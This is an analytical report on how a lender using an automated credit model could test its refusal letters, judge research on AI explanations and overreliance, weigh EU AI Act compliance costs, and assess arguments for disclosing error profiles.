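A refusal letter can be truthful and lawful and still not help the person who reads it. The lender's auditor can check each letter against the log, but the lender has to test the letter with readers to find out whether they understand it and can act on it. Before the test, the lender has to decide what effect the letter should have.

| Outcome | What would show it at the lender |
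|---|---|
| Comprehension | A reader can say which fact counted most against the applicant |
| Justified trust | Readers accept correct refusals more often than wrong ones |
| Detection of errors | A reader notices that the letter lists a missed payment she made on time |
| Successful challenge | She sends proof before the deadline and the lender corrects its decision |
| Better later applications | She pays off part of her card, reapplies and gets the loan |

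These outcomes don't always go together. An applicant may understand that her card balance counted against her but not notice that the balance is wrong. Another may notice the mistake but assume the lender won't listen. Trust needs particular care, because a letter that raises trust has still failed if it makes people more willing to accept every refusal.

### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

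Asking readers whether they liked a letter is much cheaper than measuring any of these outcomes, but it can mislead, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for invented people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, a third of them received useful explanations, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received uninformative ones, for example that claiming at 70 pays this person the most in the long run. The rest received none.

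In the test, people who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had seen none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI helper, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which explanations were useful.

Whether empty explanations reassure people is less clear. In a well-known 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier even when the only reason given was needing to make copies, provided the favour was small. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which real and empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system by the same amount. But in their own experiment, people who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people who got none. Participants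 who performed well were more satisfied whatever they had read. Refused applicants may likewise give a good letter a low rating because they didn't get the loan.

Ratings of fairness have a similar weakness. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), an AI recruitment system explained its decisions to job seekers, who rated it as fairer than the hiring they had experienced before. These ratings don't show that the job seekers could have recognised an unfair rejection.

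Surveys can still show who feels badly served. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the survey that Smith and Luka's guide for managers drew on. The 400 respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current transparency practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
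| Know or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Publicising the cards would probably not close this gap, because end-users who already knew them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. End-users' needs also depended on the question they were asking. For a low-stakes question, 12% put a tool's usage limits among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 44% for a question about health.

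The survey has limits beyond its focus on generative AI and perceived availability. For example, 121 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. Smith and colleagues also found most of the policymakers through personal contacts, who may not be typical. The results are a good reason to involve ordinary users in designing explanations, but they can't show which explanations work.

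### Spotting a wrong refusal

The most relevant experiment for the lender comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit-card applications and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging each decision. Two decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

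- The algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant did not have.
- It relied entirely on one real debt-collection record and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had considered and how much each mattered. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

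| Explanation | All five judged correctly | Wrong record | Reliance on one fact | Ignored facts | Confident they could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts considered | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

The first column of figures is the average share of correct judgements across the five cases. People who saw the rule were the least accurate overall, although they were more confident than those who saw only the data. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led readers to check whether the lender had followed it rather than whether it made sense. They did not test this directly, but it fits the pattern. Someone who reads "refuse if there is a debt-collection record" and sees such a record may conclude that nothing is wrong.

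The explanations that focused on the facts considered were slightly better at helping people catch the wrong record, perhaps because they listed fewer facts to check. The best explanation therefore depends on which errors a lender makes. If nearly all are wrong records, a short list of reasons may work better than a complete list of data.

More detail had mixed effects on comprehension. Only 46% of people who saw the data alone understood the algorithm's role, and this fell to 34% among those who also saw the rule. But 85% of those who saw the rule could name the most important fact, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. People seem to learn what an explanation emphasises, sometimes at the expense of other information.

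The lender's own applicants would probably score lower. Participants earned money for reading carefully, and they knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. Three of the five decisions were wrong, which is probably a far higher share than at a real lender. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compares explanations with each other and can't show how much better any of them was than no explanation.

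### Whether explanations make people trust wrong outputs

Most research on trust concerns people who use AI advice to make decisions, like the lender's reviewers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms.

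Recent results suggest that explanations make advice more persuasive without helping people tell when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. People did slightly better overall with explanations because they followed correct advice more often.

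Older studies were more worrying. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more incorrect recommendations and did not improve their overall performance. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that when the model was wrong, people tended to have more confidence in it the more it explained. A reviewer at the lender could likewise accept incorrect refusals if every recommended refusal came with a fluent paragraph.

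Showing people the evidence may be safer than showing them the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations tended to say they relied on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence relied on it less. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. The lender could still show reviewers the payslips before the model's reasons.

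*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that wrong AI suggestions misled 40.2% of people without experience with AI and 32.3% of those who had it. A lender that tests its letters on its own engineers could therefore underestimate how easily a wrong reason will persuade an applicant.

Lukassen and colleagues used language models as test readers for explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations did not make the models' judgements more accurate, but they did make the models more confident, even when the text had no useful content. These results are weak evidence of how people would react, and a letter that a language model understands may still confuse an applicant.

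Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the system in question. In a panel experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired American workers through an online labour market, and 1,502 of them completed the final survey. The researchers told each worker that they had been assigned to a better-paid or worse-paid task, either by an algorithm or by a member of staff. Everyone actually did the same work, rating experts' comments on the benefits of AI, its risks, or fashion. Several days later, the workers answered a survey on using algorithms in public policy that appeared to come from a different employer.

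Workers who had an algorithm as their boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, but their views on policy did not measurably change. The comments did change some views. For example, workers who read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. So people are open to information about AI, even when it contradicts their earlier opinions. But this also means the lender might gain applicants' trust by enclosing a leaflet on AI's benefits that contains no information about whether the lender's own model is any good.

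### Using a counterfactual to reapply

The lender's letter tells the applicant that she would have passed if she had been using 40% of her card limit. Such counterfactual explanations are appealing because they suggest what to do next, but people can find them confusing. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on important features. Refused applicants might understand them better because they have more reason to study the advice.

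Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a bank that advises a refused applicant to raise her account balance to $14,000. She may assume that similar applicants need similar changes, but this can be false if the model is complex. The lender's applicant might also assume that using 30% of her credit limit would be at least as good as using 40%. The lender can check this by rerunning her application at every level below 40%, and should change the advice if she would be refused at any of them.

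A counterfactual may be less useful for contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) considers how far these explanations help people detect different kinds of error, and proposes modifications to make them more suitable. For example, "you would have passed with a higher income" helps an applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly, because she then knows which figure to check, but it does not help if her income is correct and the model refused her because it underrates seasonal workers.

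None of these experiments followed refused applicants until they applied again. The lender could do so by recording which letter each person received and whether a later application succeeded, though it would miss anyone who applied to a competitor.

### Whether people contest decisions

People say they want a way to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems. Six features of the systems varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

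| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human is involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can choose human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

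Job seekers did not value an appeal more when wrongful rejections were more common. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value the right to appeal partly for its own sake. If so, a lender can't justify removing that right by pointing to a more accurate model. But the job seekers only chose between descriptions and never read an explanation or lodged an appeal, so their answers don't show how many would use either.

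The experiment with American workers gives a rough idea of how many people contest a decision. When the researchers offered a box for comments on the assignment, 36% of workers used it, and about three-quarters of those had the worse-paid task. If the researchers split the tasks evenly, just over half of the disappointed workers complained. A lender would probably see a far smaller share, because the workers already had the box on their screen, whereas a refused borrower has to find a bank statement and send it in.

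The wording of the invitation to challenge a decision may also matter. The letters in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) tell readers that they can do so, but warn that the provider will reconsider only if they give "a valid, appropriate reason". This could discourage someone who suspects a mistake but can't prove it. All four explanations carried the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether it did. The lender's own letter is more inviting because it says what proof to send and lets people ask for a review even when the facts are right.

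### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the flood of compulsory information neither understandable nor useful. Each notice may be reasonable by itself, but a new one about AI competes for a loan applicant's attention with a privacy policy, the credit terms and probably a cookie request. Other critics add that disclosure can create the illusion of change, which benefits companies that want to avoid other changes.

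The FCA experiment supports part of this argument, since people who received the decision rule made worse judgements than those who did not. But more than 90% of participants in every group noticed that the debt-collection record was wrong. People can evidently use a statement about a specific case, at least when they have a reason to read it. The argument is much stronger against a general notice that "we use automated tools" than against a letter that lists the applicant's own missed payment.

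Defenders of disclosure also reply that a notice can work even if its recipient never reads it, because having to write it disciplines the sender. A lender that must give reasons for a hundred refusals a day has to know what its model does. A manager who sees "your postcode" in a draft letter may ask the vendor to remove that feature before anyone complains. This discipline weakens if nobody checks the statements. Shen and colleagues cite US food labels as a warning. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agency and the Department of Agriculture stopped checking labels by random sampling.

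Notices also serve competitors and intermediaries, such as debt advisers who can spot patterns across many letters. US law lets companies sue rivals over misleading labels. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued over claims Coca-Cola made about pomegranate juice.

However, a company that expects hostile readers has a reason to say as little as possible. Shen and colleagues point out that AI developers may prefer to break California's law on disclosing training data and risk penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, because complying could give copyright owners evidence for much larger claims. A lender might likewise keep its reasons vague to avoid supplying evidence against itself. The replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider are therefore convincing only where the rules specify what a notice must contain and someone checks that it is true.

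### A test before the lender sends 37,000 letters

The lender could compare two versions of its refusal letter. The short version gives the main reasons, the counterfactual and the instructions for objecting. The long version adds a table listing every fact the software received, with its source. The FCA results suggest the table might help people notice missing information but make a single wrong entry harder to spot.

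The lender should test the letters on a paid panel, because it can't put deliberate mistakes in letters to real applicants. The panel should resemble its applicants, including people who have been refused credit and people who read the language less easily. Each person reads one version, applied to three invented applicants in random order:

- One letter lists a missed payment, but the applicant's bank statement shows that she paid on time.
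- One refusal ignores income from a second job that the applicant declared on her form.
- One refusal is correct, which shows whether a version makes people challenge everything.

For the two wrongful refusals, the lender counts an error as corrected only if the reader identifies the problem and chooses the right proof to send, so clicking "I disagree" is not enough. The lender also asks one comprehension question: "If this applicant reduces her card balance to €1,600 and reapplies, will she get the loan?" The right answer is "possibly, but the lender does not promise it". A reader who answers "yes" could repay a debt believing that the loan is certain.

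The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. If 1,000 of the year's refusals rest on a mistake, an improvement of five percentage points would help about 50 people. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lender needs this many people for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

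The lender should recruit about 1,600 people per version, or 3,200 in total. The FCA calculated that it needed 2,215 per version to detect the same difference, because it compared three explanations with a fourth and so set a stricter threshold. The FCA also counted missing answers as wrong. The lender should do the same. Otherwise, a tedious letter could appear to work best because weak readers gave up and their missing answers were not counted.

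Before it sees any results, the lender should write down its rule for choosing:

1. Reject a version if fewer than 70% of readers answer the comprehension question correctly, or if it raises challenges to the correct refusal by more than five points.
2. Choose the version with the higher rate of corrected errors, weighting each type of error by how common it is in the auditor's sample of real refusals.
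3. If the difference is within the margin of error, send the shorter letter.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Short letter | Long letter |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the comprehension question correctly | 74% | 72% |
| Corrected the wrong payment record | 84% | 82% |
| Corrected the ignored income | 41% | 52% |
| Challenged the correct refusal | 7% | 8% |
| Called the letter clear | 81% | 70% |

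Both versions pass the first step. If the two errors are equally common, the long letter scores 67% and the short one 62.5%, even though fewer people call the long letter clear. If wrong records are nine times as common as ignored income, the short letter scores 79.7% and the long one 79.0%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the lender sends the short letter. A lender that chose the weights after seeing the results could choose ones that favor the version it already preferred.

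A test with real letters would take much longer. Suppose that applicants now get an error corrected in 6 of every 1,000 refusals and the lender hopes to raise that to 9. The lender would have to send about 13,000 copies of each version to detect the improvement reliably, which would take more than eight months. It should still record every correction after the launch, because real applicants may behave differently from a paid panel. It should count corrections separately from complaints, since a confusing letter can also lead to more complaints.

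## Weighing the cost of disclosure against its use

The lender's test can show which refusal letter works better, but not whether either letter is worth its cost. The same question applies to the documentation and the audit. The lender should first group its costs by what makes them grow, because a cost that looks small for one system can become large over a year of decisions.

| Cost grows with | Examples at the lender | If applications double |
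|---|---|---|
| Systems and versions | Technical documentation, master record, impact assessment | About the same |
| Audits | Auditor's fee, staff time, public summary | Slightly higher |
| Decisions | Refusal letters, reviews, corrections | About double |

A vendor can spread the cost of documentation over its customers. If it spends €7,000 and 50 lenders buy the model, that comes to €140 each. A lender that commissions its own model pays the whole sum.

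### The European Commission's estimates

In a 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated what the AI Act would cost firms. It estimated how many hours an average firm would spend on each duty and multiplied them by average wages in the information and communication sector. The results are maximum costs for one average system.

| Duty | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
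| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Provider, if it doesn't already follow normal engineering practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Deployer, every year |

Data, documentation and information together cost €10,780. The Commission assumed that firms would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. That is about 4% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop.

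For the lender, the Commission's estimate for human oversight is the most misleading figure, because it is priced per system while the lender's oversight work grows with the number of decisions. The estimate covers about a tenth of one employee's time, or roughly 165 hours a year, which is 16 seconds for each of the lender's 37,000 refusals. Spending five minutes reviewing each refusal would take almost two full-time employees and cost about €145,000 a year at the Commission's rates.

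The Commission also estimated the cost of outside certification, which is not required for the lender's model. It estimated that a notified body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review the documents and €1,000 to €2,000 a day to audit the provider's quality management system, the written procedures a firm uses to control its own work.

### Why other estimates are higher

Some published figures are much higher, mostly because they include more. The European Commission took its numbers from its 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to DataGuidance, the study put the total for an average AI product at about €30,000 a year, or 17% of the investment in it. This agrees with the table, where the five figures add up to €29,277. The Commission reached its lower figure by leaving out robustness and oversight and subtracting the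 cost of work that firms would do anyway.

The largest estimate, up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product, came from Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) says Mueller included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission left out because most AI companies supposedly have one already. Tech Monitor quotes the supporting study's estimate of €193,000 to €330,050 to set up such a system and assess one product, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. The upper figure plus one year's upkeep is about €400,000. The Commission replied that a company starting from nothing would be a "truly exceptional case". CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the supporting study, also called Mueller's figure too high.

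Both sides could be right about different vendors. An established supplier to banks probably has most of these procedures, while a start-up with five employees may have none. If the lender's vendor raises its price to cover the cost of complying with the Act, the lender should ask which procedures are new.

The Commission's own reviewers were not satisfied with its figures either. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the board rejected a first draft of the impact assessment in December 2020. It approved the second but complained that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels". The draft's summary of benefits listed the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". We therefore cannot tell from the official figures whether the duties are worth their cost.

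Nobody has yet measured what the high-risk duties cost in practice, because most of them don't begin until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act for 2029. The nearest measured costs come from the GDPR. In a survey that the 2021 impact assessment cites, 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, including 16% that had spent more than €50,000. Those sums cover compliance with the whole of a broader law, but they suggest that costs could vary widely around an average of €7,000.

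The Commission's later estimate of savings also fits poorly with its first estimate of costs. In 2021 it expected all high-risk systems to cost providers a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Eunews (2025) reports that the Commission expected relief for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to save at least €225 million a year. The two figures cover different firms and periods, but savings that large suggest that the original estimate was too low or that the new one is optimistic.

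### What readers can do with the information

Other drawbacks arise only after someone reads what the lender has disclosed. They depend much more on what is disclosed and who reads it than on the number of pages.

| Risk | Items that carry it | Tier where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Weights, source code, exact feature definitions | Public and applicants; auditors who also work for rivals |
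| Gaming | Rules about facts that applicants can change cheaply | Public and applicants |
| Leakage | Exact scores, large numbers of counterfactuals, figures for tiny groups, other people's records | Public and applicants; auditors who take data away |
| Liability | Known limits, impact assessments, audit findings | Internal documents and the full audit report |

Copying mainly threatens the vendor, which may have spent years on a model that a rival could reproduce in a day from its weights. The usual defence of trade secrecy is that it gives a developer time to recover its investment. Rivals can eventually take an ordinary product apart or invent the same thing themselves, which limits how long the secret lasts. Cofone and Strandburg argue that these limits barely work for decision systems, because the results are scattered among thousands of people and only the decision-maker holds the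 data. Secrecy can then last long after the developer has recovered its costs.

They see almost no case for secrecy when a public body pays a developer directly for a custom system, because the price already covers the development. A lender that commissions its own model is in a similar position, although it may still want an advantage over other lenders. For an off-the-shelf model like the lender's, a time limit on secrecy would be a reasonable compromise: the vendor could show the weights to auditors now and to outside researchers after a few years. Whatever the contract says, an authority or court can review a claim of trade secrecy when an applicant asks for an explanation, as the EU Court held in C-203/22.

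Gaming is possible less often than decision-makers claim. Cofone and Strandburg set four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming. The disclosed fact must be an imperfect proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change that fact, and to do so without too much expense or effort. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

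| What an applicant might do | Imperfect measure | Changeable | Cheap | No real improvement | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply in the high season, when the last three payslips look best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raise her card limit to €8,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay off €1,800 of card debt | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Make her oldest account older | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

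The lender can respond by improving the measure instead of hiding it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Anyone could meet a requirement of ten hours of volunteering in a weekend, but the charity can publish a requirement of ten hours a week over five years, because few people would do that much just to get the job. Similarly, twelve months of payslips are harder to exploit than three, and more accurate for seasonal workers. The lender could also consider the size of a card debt, not just its share of the limit, so that a higher limit alone would help an applicant less.

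Explanations that are harmless individually can together reveal how the model works. If the model were a simple scorecard that added points for 30 yes-or-no facts, someone could learn the whole scorecard by submitting one invented application, then 30 more, each changing a different fact, and seeing the exact scores. A more complex model would take many more attempts. "Narrowly below" reveals far less than a score, but each counterfactual in a letter still shows where the cut-off lies for one person. A company that collected thousands of letters could use them to train a rough copy of the model. The lender can make copying harder by giving one counterfactual per refusal and investigating bursts of nearly identical applications.

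Totals can leak personal data in a similar way. If the lender reported that it had refused all three applicants from a small minority in one town, their neighbours would know that each had been refused. The lender should combine small groups and publish yearly instead of weekly, since a reader could compare two weekly tables and work out what happened to one new applicant. It should also build the reference borrower in its letters from the average of many people, because a comparison with one real customer would disclose that customer's finances.

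Liability can also stop people from writing things down. Suppose an engineer records in March that a lender's model underrates seasonal workers, and the lender fixes the fault in September. A hotel worker refused a loan in June can use that note to show that the lender knew. Next time, the engineer may report a fault by phone instead of documenting it, so the auditor and the next engineer never learn of it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the omissions are not recorded.

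The lender can reduce this fear by separating facts from legal opinions. The engineer should record what the fault does, how many people it affects, who will fix it and by when. A lawyer, not the engineer, should judge whether it breaks the law, and can do so in a separate document. A dated record of a quick repair can also help the lender's defence. If engineers are afraid to mention a fault, the lender cannot fix it.

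### Cofone and Strandburg's argument

All four risks are real in some cases, but each is also a convenient excuse for a firm with something to hide. Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, propose a way to test such excuses. Their argument has six steps:

1. A lender acts partly on the public's behalf. Laws on discrimination and consumer protection give private firms duties to the public, and outsiders cannot easily see how well a firm performs them.
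2. The lender's interests differ from the public's. It pays for improvements to its decisions, while the people it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm when it doesn't make them.
3. Secrecy can hide poor work, so the lender has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of gaming and copying. Its claims may be true, but someone else has to test them.
4. Error profiles and outcomes by group reveal almost nothing that an applicant could fake or a rival could copy.
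5. The lender should therefore publish those figures first.
6. If they show a bad pattern, the lender has to justify it. If it cannot, it has to disclose more, either publicly or to a body bound by confidentiality.

Their example of PredPol, a program that predicts crimes for police departments, supports the second step. They cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. A department will complain if the program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in whether the department keeps using it.

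The argument for testing what lenders say does not need its first step, which is the most controversial because many lenders would say that they work for their shareholders. It is enough that the law already forbids lenders to discriminate, and that lenders know far more about their own decisions than anyone who might enforce that law.

The fourth step is mostly convincing. An applicant who learns that the lender wrongly refuses 30% of reliable borrowers in her group still doesn't know what to put on her form. A rival might learn that the lender is turning away good customers and offer them loans, which would hurt the lender but help the people it refused.

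The pattern of errors also shows how seriously to take each excuse.

| Errors | Claim that applicants will game the system | Claim that rivals will copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Few, in every group | Usually weak, because an accurate test is hard to fake | Strong |
| Many, in every group | Weak, because it already misjudges so many people | Weak, because there is little worth copying |
| Moderate and similar between groups | Plausible, if the firm shows that gaming would outweigh honest corrections | Plausible for a limited time |
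| Moderate and different between groups | Outweighed in most cases by the need to find the cause | Outweighed in most cases by the need to find the cause |

### The lender's error profile

The lender estimates how many of its 100,000 applicants would repay a loan and compares this with its decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| Refused although they would repay | 5,400 (12%) | 8,400 (30%) |
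| Would not repay | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Approved although they would not repay | 2,400 (16%) | 1,400 (12%) |
| All errors | 7,800 (13% of applicants) | 9,800 (24.5% of applicants) |

These figures imply that 5.7% of approved borrowers in group A and 6.7% in group B will eventually default. The auditor found that only 4% in each group had defaulted, because many of the loans still had years to run.

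If the estimate is right, mistakes cause most of the gap between the groups' approval rates. If the lender refused 12% of reliable applicants in group B, as it does in group A, it would approve 5,040 more people, and group B's approval rate would rise from 52.5% to 65.1%, compared with 70% for group A. The remaining difference would reflect the larger share of group B applicants who would not repay.

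If a bad loan loses €3,000 and a good one earns €400, the lender can turn away seven reliable borrowers to avoid one defaulter and still come out ahead. The lender might defend its errors on this basis, but the same sums apply to both groups, so they do not explain why it wrongly refuses six people in group B for every undeserved approval, compared with just over two in group A. It could reply that more of group B's applicants have scores near the cut-off, where mistakes are common, but this is less convincing because the auditor found that the model overstates group B's risk there.

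The lender therefore has to explain its decisions under Cofone and Strandburg's test. They would accept part of its secrecy, because a lender that makes few undeserved approvals is more believable when it says it worries about gaming. It could keep the exact payslip rule from the public for now, but it should show the rule to the auditor and publish the estimated error rates.

### When nobody knows the true outcome

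The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the 37,000 refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loan. The lender can estimate the answer in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- It can extend the pattern among approved borrowers to people with lower scores. This assumes that the pattern continues below the cut-off.
- It can look up refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. Those who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not.
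- It can have experienced staff review a sample of refusals in depth. They may share the model's prejudices.
- It can lend to a few randomly chosen people whom it would normally refuse. This gives the best evidence, but some of them will end up with debts they cannot pay.

Cofone and Strandburg give three replies to this objection. First, a firm that cannot produce any error profile for an important system has already failed a minimum standard. Second, approval rates by group are available even when true outcomes are not, and a large gap between groups is enough reason to ask for an explanation. Third, a duty to publish error profiles would make firms collect data they now have no reason to collect.

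The reply about approval rates is weaker than it looks, because groups may really differ in their ability to repay. A duty to publish estimates also gives firms a reason to choose the method that produces the smallest error rate. Cofone and Strandburg would require firms to use the best available methods and disclose which ones they used.

The lender can also state how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the conclusion. It approved 19,600 people in group B who it believes will repay, and it estimates that 8,400 of those it refused were also reliable. For its rate of wrongful refusals in that group to be 12%, the true number would have to be only about 2,670, less than a third of the estimate. If the true number were 5,600, a third lower than estimated, the rate would still be 22%. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that group B fares worse, but much less confident about the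 exact figure of 30%.

The lender had planned to state on its public page that nobody has measured wrongful refusals. That is still true, but the lender should now add the estimate, the method and this range.

### Who checks the figures

The people who review confidential disclosures also have interests of their own. An auditor wants the next contract, an agency may want to avoid a fight with a powerful industry, and a consumer group may want publicity. Cofone and Strandburg admit they have no perfect solution, but they suggest looking closely at how auditors are paid, relying on expert agencies mainly to supervise private firms, and perhaps giving representatives of affected people a legal duty of loyalty to them. Reviewers also need to understand both lending and data science, which few people do.

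This is a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge. They want firms to publish error profiles first so the public can decide when to demand more disclosure. But the lender calculates its own profile, and outsiders cannot check it without the repayment records, so someone with confidential access has to verify the figures before they can trigger such demands. The lender can reduce this dependence by publishing the counts and the method, so researchers can at least repeat the arithmetic and spot implausible assumptions. A regulator could also ask a second auditor to recalculate a few lenders' figures each year without warning.

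### What a corrected refusal costs

The lender can also use the error profile to estimate how much its letters cost per corrected refusal. An estimated 13,800 of the 37,000 people it refuses in a year would have repaid. If each letter costs €1.50 and 3% of those wrongly refused get the error corrected, the lender spends €55,500 to correct 414 refusals, or about €134 per correction.

All of these figures are invented, so the lender should see how the result changes when it varies them.

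| Assumptions | People helped | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 414 | €134 |
| 1% get a correction | 138 | €402 |
| 10% get a correction | 1,380 | €40 |
| Each letter costs €5 | 414 | €447 |
| Only 6,900 people wrongly refused | 207 | €268 |
| 1% corrected, €5 a letter and 6,900 wrongly refused | 69 | €2,681 |

To judge these costs, the lender needs to know what a correction is worth. A refused applicant might borrow €6,000 elsewhere for three years at 20% interest instead of 8%, and pay about €1,260 more. By that measure, the letters are worth sending in every row except the last. Some applicants would lose much more, for example if they needed the loan for a car to get to work, while others would find an equally good loan the next day.

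The price of a letter leaves out the cost of dealing with replies. If 2,000 people ask for a review and each review takes €25 of staff time, the total rises to €105,500, or €255 for each person helped. But the lender has to send a letter anyway. If a vague one costs €1 and leads to corrections for 1% of those wrongly refused, the better letter costs €18,500 more and helps 276 more people, at €67 each. This is the fairest comparison for a lender choosing between the two. It still leaves out any benefit to the 23,200 people whom the lender was right to refuse, some of whom will reduce their debts and qualify later.

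The audit costs more but can help people who never complain. Two auditors working for ten weeks at €1,500 a day each would charge €150,000. Suppose the lender spends another €30,000 on correcting the payslip calculation and this prevents 2,000 wrongful refusals in the first year. The cost is then €90 for each person helped, or €900 if the correction prevents only 200 refusals. Either figure falls in later years because the software stays fixed.

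An audit helps nobody if the lender ignores the report. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of cases in which disclosures such as published audits had led companies to change their practices. They also warn that transparency without a way to put things right can do harm, by exposing sensitive information or demanding too much effort from the people it should help. The lender should therefore set aside money to fix the problems the audit finds before it hires the auditor.

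Some disclosures cost little but are also of little use. The lender can publish the vendor's description of its training data for almost nothing. But Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly verify such a description from the model alone and cannot tell, for instance, whether the people in the data consented. The description becomes much more useful once an auditor has compared it with samples of the data.

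The benefits of documentation are the hardest to price because they are mostly mistakes that didn't happen. Suppose the lender spends €30,000 a year on its master record. When the vendor reused code 07, the lender sent 600 wrong letters a month. If good records let the lender discover such a mistake after one month instead of eight, they prevent 4,200 wrong letters. Each prevented letter costs about €7 if such a mistake happens every year, and about €36 if it happens once in five years. A wrong letter is usually less serious than a wrongful refusal, so the lender should not compare these figures directly with those for the audit.

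The three budgets also depend on one another. Without the master record, the letters may give the wrong reasons, and the auditor has to spend part of her ten weeks reconstructing old versions of the model. A lender that cut the €30,000 for the record would therefore get less for the €205,500 it spends on letters and the audit.
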